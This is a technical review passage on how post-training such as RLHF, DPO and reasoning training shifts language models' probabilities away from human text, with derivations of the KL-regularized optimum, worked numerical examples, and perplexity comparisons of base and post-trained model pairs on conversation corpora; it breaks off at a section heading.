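# Post-trained language models as predictors of human text and behavior

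## Base models, post-trained models and how a prediction is scored

A large language model is a neural network that, given a passage of text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, and the result is a base model. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The chatbots most people know are post-trained models.

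Researchers now use language models to predict how a sample of adults will answer a survey question, what a player will do in a bargaining game, what a customer will type next, and how likely a future event is. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, observe that nearly all work using language models as stand-ins for people relies on post-trained models and treats post-training as harmless or helpful. Yet post-training is meant to produce a good assistant, and it changes the probabilities a model gives. The question is whether it makes predictions less accurate, by how much, and for which targets: the wording of a human reply, the spread of opinion in a population, one person's choice, or the outcome of an event.

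### How a base model comes to match human text

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. The network gives a probability to each candidate for the next token, and the training program computes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, describes this quantity as how "surprised" the model is. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats the process.

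Average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a certain question appears many times in the corpus, and writers follow it with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A network that gives 80% to "yes" has a loss of 0.22 when the answer is "yes" and 1.61 when it is "no" (in natural logarithms), for an average of 0.50. A network that gives 99% to "yes" has a loss of 0.01 when the answer is "yes" but 4.61 when it is "no", for an average of 0.93. An even split averages 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network toward the frequencies in the text, rather than toward putting nearly all the probability on the most likely answer.

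Even the perfect predictor keeps a loss of 0.50, because the writers themselves divide. That floor is the entropy of their answers. Entropy is zero when everyone writes the same thing and, with two options, peaks at 0.69 when they split evenly. Whatever a model loses above the floor is its KL divergence from the data, which is 0.43 for the network that said 99%. In general,

average log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model).

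Minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing KL divergence from human text, because training cannot change the entropy of the data. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to argue for base models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They state that the corpus must be very large and representative of the people whose text the model should predict, and that training must converge.

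The last condition is the least likely to hold. Barolo reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. People who write a lot online contribute more text to such a corpus, so a base model could match its corpus perfectly and still mispredict a national survey.

Kang and colleagues also treat a base model as a mixture of speakers. The corpus has many authors and seldom identifies them. If c is the conversation so far, u the next utterance and z the unobserved state of the speaker (personality, beliefs, goals), the human distribution is

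p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

an average over possible speakers, weighted by how well each fits the conversation. A short context leaves many speakers possible, and the predictions spread out accordingly.

### What post-training optimizes

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and continue training on them with the same log loss. The model now learns to predict whoever wrote those responses instead of the public whose writing it was first trained on. Kang and colleagues argue that developers want similar responses to the same prompt in one consistent voice, so that the speaker's personality, the main source of variety in the mixture above, stops depending on the context.

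Preference training optimizes a model to produce responses that raters approve of, rather than to imitate human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the optimal solution is the starting distribution reweighted by reward, which the next section derives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues distinguish what raters approve of from what people do, since raters tend to favor fair and cooperative answers while real players bluff and retaliate.

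Reasoning training rewards correct results. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) prints a training prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model writes out its reasoning and then a single integer, and the training program computes the reward from the known answer. The model is not rewarded for keeping any probability on the wrong answers that real pupils would give.

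Some evidence suggests that these stages mostly select from what pretraining already supplied. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the assistant character. When the researchers shifted the activations of the matching base models in this direction, the base models' descriptions of themselves moved toward helpful human types. The paper concludes that the assistant mainly inherits from human characters in the base model and acquires further traits, such as being an AI, later. Two models are a small sample, but the result fits the view of a model as a mixture of speakers, in which post-training gives a few speakers more weight and the rest less.

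### Scoring a prediction

The remaining measures are easiest to follow on the same example, in which 80 of 100 people answer "yes" and three predictors give "yes" probabilities of 80%, 99% and 50%.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to make them match. The predictor at 99% is off by 0.19 on each of the two outcomes, so its total variation distance is 0.19. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) prefer this measure to KL divergence in *SimBench*, a test that combines twenty sets of human answers, because it lies between 0 and 1, while KL becomes infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.

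The Brier score, which suits events, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. An 80% forecast therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Calibration compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. If outcomes given a 99% probability occur 80% of the time, the gap is 19 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over groups of forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. For example, one who says 80% to each of 100 questions, 80 of which turn out "yes", is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 will turn out "no".

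| Measure | Predictor says 80% | Predictor says 99% | Predictor says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Average Brier score | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Calibration gap | 0 points | 19 points | 30 points |

All the measures rank the honest predictor first, but they rank the other two differently. Log loss ranks the overconfident predictor last because it heavily penalizes assigning only 1% to "no". Total variation distance and the Brier score rank the undecided one last. When one model gives sharper probabilities than another, the choice of measure can determine which one scores better.

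### Samples, token probabilities and verbalized distributions

Scoring a model against a population requires a distribution from the model, and there are three common ways to get one. For example, a question might ask how much people trust vaccines and offer four answers, from "a lot" to "not at all".

Researchers can estimate a model's answer probabilities by asking for a single answer many times and counting the results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. With five draws, every estimate is a multiple of 20%. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 0.7 turns an 80/20 split into roughly 88/12.

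One can also read the token probabilities for the four answers directly from the output layer. This takes a single pass and adds no sampling noise, but it works cleanly only when one token identifies each answer, so Hu and colleagues convert every question to lettered options. For a question whose answer is one of 300 airports, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that each distribution takes 300 to 900 passes. Most commercial providers also disclose probabilities for only the few most probable tokens.

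One can also ask the model for a verbalized distribution, such as 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Samples at a temperature of 1 converge on the token probabilities, but a verbalized distribution may differ from both. It describes a population, and it can be accurate even when the model's own answers hardly vary.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models a coin's bias and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips in one response.

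The same researchers then compared model predictions with the opinions of demographic groups on three sets of questions. GPT-4's total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it verbalized the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 when measured by token probabilities. A uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than uniform guessing with the first two methods and worse with the third. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 when verbalizing the distribution (0.291) but better by token probabilities (0.455).

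Later work found the same sensitivity. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeated single answers from Llama-3.3-70B about where travelers from one airport would fly had almost no spread, while its verbalized distributions covered 34 or 35 destinations. In *BehaviorBench*, a set of prediction tasks from behavioral science, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked models under both sampling and verbalizing, and the two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.51. Centaur-70B, a Llama model further trained on choices from psychology experiments, came second under sampling and last of 17 under verbalizing. Verbalizing does not always help. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an experiment in which stating a distribution over candidate answers improved the Brier score and calibration error on several datasets but worsened both for the small model Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

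This matters when comparing base and post-trained models because base models do not reliably follow instructions, including an instruction to state percentages. Hu and colleagues therefore read base models by token probabilities and post-trained models by verbalized distributions. When they checked this choice by reading post-trained models by token probabilities, many scored far below a uniform guess. Using the better readout for each kind of model is reasonable for finding the best available predictor, but it is less suited to measuring what post-training did to the probabilities, since the readout changes along with the model. For simulating respondents, the accuracy of the samples also matters. Meister and colleagues found samples less accurate than the verbalized distribution for all five models they compared this way, with errors 9% to 44% larger.

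### What a matched pair controls for

Most of the evidence on post-training comes from testing a base model and the post-trained model made from it on the same data. The two share an architecture, a size and a pretraining corpus, so none of those can explain a difference between them. A base model and an assistant from different companies may differ in all three. Developers must release both versions for this comparison to be possible, which rules out the strongest commercial systems. All 120 pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

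Prompt format is the most obvious remaining variable. A base model continues a text, but instruction-tuned models may not. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave instruction-tuned models the first 500 words of a document, and they tended to summarize it or answer questions in it until a system prompt instructed them to continue in the same style. Base models, in turn, may not give a permitted answer unless the prompt sets one up. When Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a half-finished line of structured data for the model to complete, base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted decisions. With looser endings that share fell below 10%, but this is weak evidence about whether the models could predict the decision.

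To address this, they tested both models in both formats. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted human decisions better in 9.7 comparisons for every one in which it did worse. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Using the same format for both models therefore roughly halved the ratio, but the base model still did better. They also dropped any pair of models in which either one gave the permitted decisions less than 80% of its probability on average, so the result covers only pairs that could handle the task format.

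Post-training also adds information. Its data may be more recent than the pretraining corpus, or closer to the test questions, so a post-trained model may forecast better because it was trained on more data. Reinforcement learning can also bring out test material that the base model had already memorized. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models whose benchmark scores rise even when the rewards are random, and calls this kind of contamination a substantial confound in early studies built on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) treats leakage as a serious problem for Qwen models but not for Llama.

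Web pages collected in recent years contain chatbot output, and Milička and colleagues note that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral. They used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a comparatively clean case. If a base model has already learned some assistant style, the gap between it and its post-trained version probably understates the full effect of assistant training on predictions.

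Papers also use these terms loosely. Huang and colleagues compare their fine-tuned models with "untuned" backbones, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, but both backbones are already post-trained. Meta released Llama-3.3-70B only in an instruction-tuned version, and the pretrained-only version of the Qwen model has the suffix "Base". "Untuned" there means not yet trained on the researchers' behavioral data, so the improvement they report is over an assistant. Other papers call whatever checkpoint they started from the "base" model, so the checkpoint's name is a better guide than the label.

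## How reward training changes a predictive distribution

Preference training and most reasoning training raise the average reward of a model's responses. With the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, this objective has an exact solution. One can use that solution to calculate how a given reward changes a model's predictions of people and under what conditions that reward could improve them.

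### The optimum

Take one prompt and all the responses x that a model might give to it. The starting model gives each response a probability π0(x), and a reward function gives it a score r(x). Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0),

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the size of the KL penalty, so a small β makes movement cheap.

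Without a KL penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that even perfect exploration and a perfect reward function would not prevent it, because putting any probability on the second-best response lowers the expected reward.

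With the penalty, the solution is

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,  with Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β).

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(x) = β [log π*(x) − log π0(x) + log Z], and put the result into J. The π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so only π* maximizes the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

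Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, a base model gives the probability of each response, and the trained model gives that probability conditional on the response being good. The two distributions are the same only when every likely response is equally good.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this reading to sample from the posterior without training the language model. The method runs several copies of a frozen model on the same task, uses a small separate model to estimate how much reward each copy will earn, and repeatedly drops the copies with low estimates and duplicates those with high ones. On three simulated environments, including a web shop, it beat prompting, and with enough computation it beat GRPO, a standard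 reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights. Because the method leaves the language model unchanged, the prior is still available as a separate model and can be used to predict what is likely.

After ordinary reward training, only the product of the prior and the evidence remains. If a trained model gives an answer 83%, the base model may have given it 83% and the reward may have been neutral, or the base model may have given it 40% and the reward may have raised it to 83%. The trained probabilities alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Someone with the reward function and β could divide out the reward's effect, but a user of the finished model normally has neither.

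### When reward improves a prediction

Let p(x) be the share of people who give response x. The model's average log loss on their responses is −E_p[log π0] before training and −E_p[log π*] after it. Since log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z, the difference is

change in log loss = log Z − E_p[r]/β,

where E_p[r] is the average reward that human responses would earn. A positive number means that training made the prediction worse.

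Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality log Z is at least E_π0[r]/β. Training can therefore reduce the loss only if the average reward is higher for human data than for the base model's outputs, that is, if E_p[r] > E_π0[r]. This condition is not sufficient. For large β, log Z is approximately E_π0[r]/β + Var_π0(r)/(2β²), so the difference E_p[r] − E_π0[r] has to exceed about Var_π0(r)/(2β). Stronger reward training (smaller β) therefore requires a larger difference.

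If a base model already matches people, reward training cannot improve its predictions. The two averages are then equal, and the change reduces to KL(p ‖ π*), which is zero only if every response people give earns the same reward.

Reward training can make an inaccurate base model better at predicting people if the reward happens to shift its probabilities in the right direction. In the example from the previous section, 80% of people answer "yes". Suppose the base model assigns "yes" a probability of 60%, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". At β = 1.02, training raises this probability to 80% and lowers the log loss by 0.09 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss in natural logarithms). A smaller β makes training overshoot 80%. Below about β = 0.46, the model assigns "yes" a probability of more than 93% and predicts worse than before training.

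The derivative of log Z with respect to 1/β is the trained model's average reward, so the loss is lowest when that average equals the average reward of human responses. Training further raises the reward and worsens the prediction. Developers have no reason to stop at this point, since they want answers that are better than the average person's.

Training on correct answers is an example of this. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) observes that a reward for correctness can lower entropy by moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, without reducing variety among the right ones. The formula gives the same result, because two answers with equal reward keep their relative probabilities. But the wrong answers matter when predicting people. If a model matches the answers of pupils, 70% of whom solve a problem, and training raises its accuracy to 99%,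 its log loss on the pupils' answers rises by 0.78 nats, even if the proportions within the right and wrong answers don't change.

Preference training raises the same difficulty, since what raters approve of can differ from what people do, as Shapira and colleagues argue in the case of bargaining. The extreme case is a hard ban, such as the target Korbak and colleagues describe, which gives zero probability to any text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Suppose 5% of human replies contain a curse word and the original model matches that rate. The ban then lowers the log loss on each of the other replies by about 0.05 nats but makes the overall log loss infinite.

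### A worked example, and what temperature can repair

Suppose people choose among four options, A to D, in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the base model predicts these shares exactly. Its log loss is then 1.28 nats, which is the entropy of the answers and the lowest possible loss.

Now suppose option A has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The factor for A is exp(2) = 7.39, so Z = 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 = 3.56. The trained model gives A 83%, and the other three options split the remaining 17% in their original proportions. The change in log loss is log 3.56 − 0.4/0.5 = 1.27 − 0.80 = 0.47 nats.

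If option D gets the reward instead, with β = 0.4, its probability is multiplied by exp(2.5) = 12.18 before normalization. Z is 2.12, and D goes from last place to first, with 58%. Expected log loss under the original distribution rises by log 2.12 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.50 nats, almost the same as in the previous example.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
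| People, and the base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 | 0 |
| Reward on A, β = 0.5 | 83% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| The same, flattened at temperature 3.4 | 43% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 1.31 | 0.03 |
| Reward on D, β = 0.4 | 19% | 14% | 9% | 58% | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Reward on D, β = 1 | 34% | 26% | 17% | 23% | 1.36 | 0.06 |

Similar losses can need different corrections. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which flattens the distribution when T is above 1 but never changes the order of the options. When the reward favored the option that was already the most popular, the order is still right and flattening works well. A temperature of about 3.4 recovers all but 0.03 of the 0.47 nats. The rest is not recovered because the same exponent also flattens the differences among B, C and D, which were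 already correct.

When the reward made D the favorite, no temperature restores the order. The log loss falls steadily as the temperature rises, so flattening can do no better than the uniform distribution, which carries a penalty of 0.11 nats and contains no information about what people prefer.

A single temperature also applies to every question, including those the reward left alone. On such a question, where the trained model still gives 40/30/20/10, a temperature of 3.4 adds 0.05 nats of loss. The loss from the reward also depends on how much people disagree. If 97% of people choose A and 1% choose each of the others, the same reward on A at β = 0.5 adds 0.03 nats instead of 0.47. SimBench makes it possible to check this dependence on real answers.

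In the last row of the table, a weak reward on the rarest option makes the distribution more spread out than the human one, but the prediction still gets worse. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, derives that the optimum of KL-regularized training always has lower entropy than the reference model, but this row is a counterexample. A rise or fall in diversity alone is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts people.

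### Preference collapse

The example so far used arbitrary rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard RLHF does not carry a population's division of opinion into the trained model, even with a perfect reward model fitted to many people's choices.

Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). The difference between two rewards therefore encodes the share of raters who prefer each response. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other, the rewards differ only slightly, but a model trained to maximize reward without a KL penalty gives the first response every time. With the KL penalty and β = 1, the trained model's odds between the two responses are the raters' odds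 multiplied by the reference model's odds.

In one example from Xiao and colleagues, a user asks for a drink suggestion and the possible responses are coffee and tea. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee. If the reference model gives coffee a 90% probability, the trained model suggests it 95% of the time. If the reference model gives coffee a 10% probability, the trained model suggests it 21% of the time. The trained model matches the raters' 70% only if the reference model is evenly split. When the reference probability is close to 0 or 1, the raters' preferences have little effect, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. For randomly drawn pairs of responses, they found that Llama-2-7B's reference probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect response length is the cause, because a text's probability shrinks with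 every added token, so two texts of different lengths can differ enormously in probability. Replacing KL with other divergences of the same family does not remove the bias.

The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the term −log π(x) added to the reward. The optimum is then exp(r(x)) divided by its sum over all responses, which is exactly the distribution that the reward model implies. This formula no longer contains the prior, which carried the model's knowledge of what text looks like. Nearly all possible strings from a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens are gibberish, and a reward model that never saw gibberish may still give it a fair score. Training OPT-1.3B, a small open model, this way produced responses with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. This perplexity is computed on the model's own outputs, so it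 measures how haphazard the text became, not how well the model predicts human text. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.48 to 7.15.

A conditional version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and restores the prior for the rest through the ordinary KL penalty. The divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's choices on pairs of responses fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama runs with β = 1, the average response also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

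Even perfect preference matching is limited as a way to predict people, because it matches the share of raters who prefer a response from an assistant. That share may be far from the share of people who would give the response themselves. For example, most people might prefer to read a patient explanation, but few would write one. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response is a matter of opinion. The two shares are most likely to agree on these prompts.

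### Whether the objective can specify a diverse target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a diagnosis that sounds stronger, and other papers, including *MIRO*, cite it for the claim that KL-regularized training causes mode collapse by construction. If the objective could not specify a diverse target, no choice of reward would help, and every post-trained model would necessarily be a narrow predictor.

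The formula does not support so strong a claim. Dividing the optimum at one response by the optimum at another removes Z and leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The reward r(x) = β log(q(x)/π0(x)) makes q the optimum for any target q that gives some probability to every response the base model can produce and none to the others. One can therefore set q to the human distribution itself, if one knows it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a target of this kind, a mixture that keeps a chosen share of the old behavior alongside the new, and proves that the reinforcement learning objective converges to it.

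The abstract by GX-Chen and colleagues restricts the title's claim to common settings, namely a weak penalty and equal rewards for all verified answers. A weak penalty is a problem because at β = 0.001, their example, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability whenever the reference model does, and concludes that the KL term prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can still be very small. In the worked example, a reward on A with β = 0.05 leaves the other three options a combined probability of about three in a billion and raises the log loss on human answers by 11 nats.

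When two correct solutions get the same reward, training keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, so a rare solution stays rare however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues object to this bias, which is a problem for someone searching for new molecules or unusual proofs. Someone predicting people wants to keep the old ratio, provided the base model had it right. Their remedy raises the reward of good but improbable answers until all good answers are equally likely, and in their tests it increased diversity with no loss of quality. Applied to four acceptable survey answers, it would turn 40/30/20/10 into four equal shares, which would raise expected log loss by 0.11 nats if the original shares were correct. Because the remedy changes only the rewards, it also shows that the objective can specify a diverse target.

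### Where training departs from the optimum

All of this describes the distribution that training aims at. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing that target from reaching it. Several features of real training make the trained model's distribution differ from the target.

Developers usually start preference training from an instruction-tuned model, so π0 in the formula is already an assistant. The total change in log loss is then the change from instruction tuning plus log Z − E_p[r]/β, with Z computed for the instruction-tuned model. The change from instruction tuning can be large. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a model that is a mixture of an old behavior with weight w and a new behavior with weight 1 − w. If training uses only examples of the new behavior and the two do not overlap, the loss contains the term log(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 0. The optimum therefore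 drops the old behavior completely, even when the model represents it perfectly. If some training examples show the old behavior, the optimal w equals their share of the data. Actual instruction tuning starts from the base model and stops long before this limit, so the result indicates the direction of drift but is little help in estimating its size.

Developers also stop reward training early. Xiao and colleagues believe, based on public remarks, that OpenAI has done so. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, under idealized training without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over time. Stopping early therefore acts like a larger β. If each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales, t updates produce the optimum for 1/β = ηt. A run with no KL penalty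 can thus end at a moderate distribution, but which one depends on the number of updates, and further training moves it toward collapse.

Many reasoning runs use a weak penalty or none, because a strong one can reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained small models on mathematics with GRPO and found that a much larger coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. The paper suggests that a strong penalty keeps the model too close to its starting point to explore. In other settings, removing the penalty can hurt. *GUI-Libra* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The reward curves were nearly identical, but the models trained without the penalty got worse in evaluation as their training reward kept rising.

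Even a run with a sensible β can end up narrower than its target. As the rewritten objective above shows, training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the model's own samples. If the model drops a rare response completely, it never samples that response again, and the omission adds little to the divergence. Human log loss corresponds to the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ π), which penalizes omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the persistence of collapse in practice to this asymmetry, and notes that the other direction is hard to use because it requires samples from the target. Both directions have the same exact optimum, so the asymmetry can explain why a run misses its target but not why the target itself is narrow.

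Under a reward for correctness, the optimum raises the chance of a right answer on each attempt, so it must also raise the chance of at least one right answer in several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that in practice the multi-attempt figure often falls while single-attempt accuracy improves, which is evidence that training departs from this optimum. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* also argues that a shift of probability toward right answers cannot explain such losses, and proposes a penalty that applies only to changes within the target distribution.

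The largest gap for this report's purposes is that the formula applies to each prompt separately, while training covers requests to an assistant. Models are almost never rewarded for predicting how a stranger would fill in a questionnaire. Any change in those predictions happens because all prompts share the same weights, and only experiments can measure its size, since the formula doesn't give it.

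### Measured narrowing

Qwen3-14B gave less varied answers after post-training in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Liu used the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and drew ten answers per question from the base version and ten from the post-trained version, at a temperature of 1. Liu then grouped answers that scored at least 0.4 on an index of shared letter pairs. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

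The direction matches the theory, but the size of the effect depends heavily on answer length. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens took the post-trained model from 3.02 groups to 8.30 and cut its share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%, while the base model's share stayed near zero at every length. Longer texts share fewer letter pairs even when they make the same point, so part of that recovery is due to length alone. The experiment also has no human answers. Some of the narrowing may be the model settling on the truth, which is not a defect in an assistant answering a factual question. Whether it would hurt a prediction depends on how many people hold the misconception. Psych-201 allows a direct test of determinism on human choices.

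Other models narrowed far less. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave 7.87 groups and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 7.27, though Liu did not run the base versions of these two models in that comparison. Two families have published intermediate stages. In the Zephyr family, which builds on Mistral-7B, the count fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after instruction tuning and 8.01 after DPO. In the Tulu 3 family, built on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after instruction tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and a round of training on verifiable rewards. Liu could not statistically distinguish that final value from the base model's. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, which did produce most of the single-group questions in the Zephyr family. By the average count, however, instruction tuning narrowed the Zephyr model about as much as DPO did, and the Tulu 3 result suggests that the particular data and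 settings matter more than which method is used.

Liu also varied the temperature, on 50 questions with five answers each. The post-trained model's answers all fell into one group on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did on 38% at 1.5. Similarly, in the worked example, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the rewarded option's probability only from 83% to 67%, while people choose that option 40% of the time.

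## Predicting what people write next in a conversation

Conversation is convenient for measuring how far post-training moves a model's predictions, because a transcript records what the person actually wrote next and both models in a matched pair can assign that message a probability. Kang and colleagues did this with five public corpora. Their motivation was that developers now use language models as simulated users to train and test chatbots, and most of them prompt a post-trained model to play the user.

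### The corpora and the prompts

The Reddit corpus contains exchanges between two people on open-ended subjects. WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M are logs of people talking to chatbots. In MultiWOZ, one person asks another for help with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant. In DialOp, one person has private preferences for a trip and another helps plan the itinerary. Kang and colleagues drew 1,024 contexts each from Reddit, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp. Each context stops just before a message from the human user. The model writes eight versions of that message and assigns a probability to the one the person actually sent.

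Full results cover six matched pairs: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B. The post-trained Qwen3 models also had reasoning training.

A base model received the transcript as plain text, ending with the label of the person whose turn it was. A post-trained model received the transcript inside a chat prompt, with an instruction to continue as the user and write nothing else. The two models in a pair therefore differ in their prompts as well as their training.

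### Perplexity on human replies

In all 30 comparisons (six pairs on five corpora), the post-trained model had the higher perplexity on the human replies. The Reddit results are typical.

| Pair | Human replies, base | Human replies, post-trained | Own replies, base | Own replies, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
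| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

The base and post-trained models in each pair score the same human text, so the text's entropy cancels in the difference between their losses. That difference is the increase in KL divergence from human replies after post-training. On Reddit, the increase is 0.23 nats per token for Mistral, 0.56 for Llama and 2.19 for Qwen3-8B.

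The six base models had similar perplexities, between 10.7 and 14.7, while the post-trained versions ranged from 13.4 to 129.9. Mistral's perplexity rose only modestly on every corpus, by between 4% (MultiWOZ) and 30% (LMSYS-Chat). At the other extreme, Qwen3-8B's rose fifteenfold on DialOp, from 12.9 to 194.8. The size of the increase evidently depends a great deal on how the developer post-trained the model.

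Part of the Qwen3 figure may come from the scoring. Reasoning models normally write a block of reasoning before they answer. Kang and colleagues delete this block from generated replies, but human messages never had one. If they scored the human message directly after the chat prompt, the model would assign a very low probability to the first token of every message. This would raise perplexity most on short messages, and the results fit that. Post-training multiplied Qwen3-14B's perplexity by 14 on MultiWOZ, where turns are a sentence or two, but only by 1.7 on WildChat, where users can paste in long texts. Qwen2.5-14B writes no reasoning block and shows the same pattern more weakly (3.9 on MultiWOZ and 1.5 on WildChat), so the missing block can only be part of the explanation.

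### Perplexity on the model's own replies

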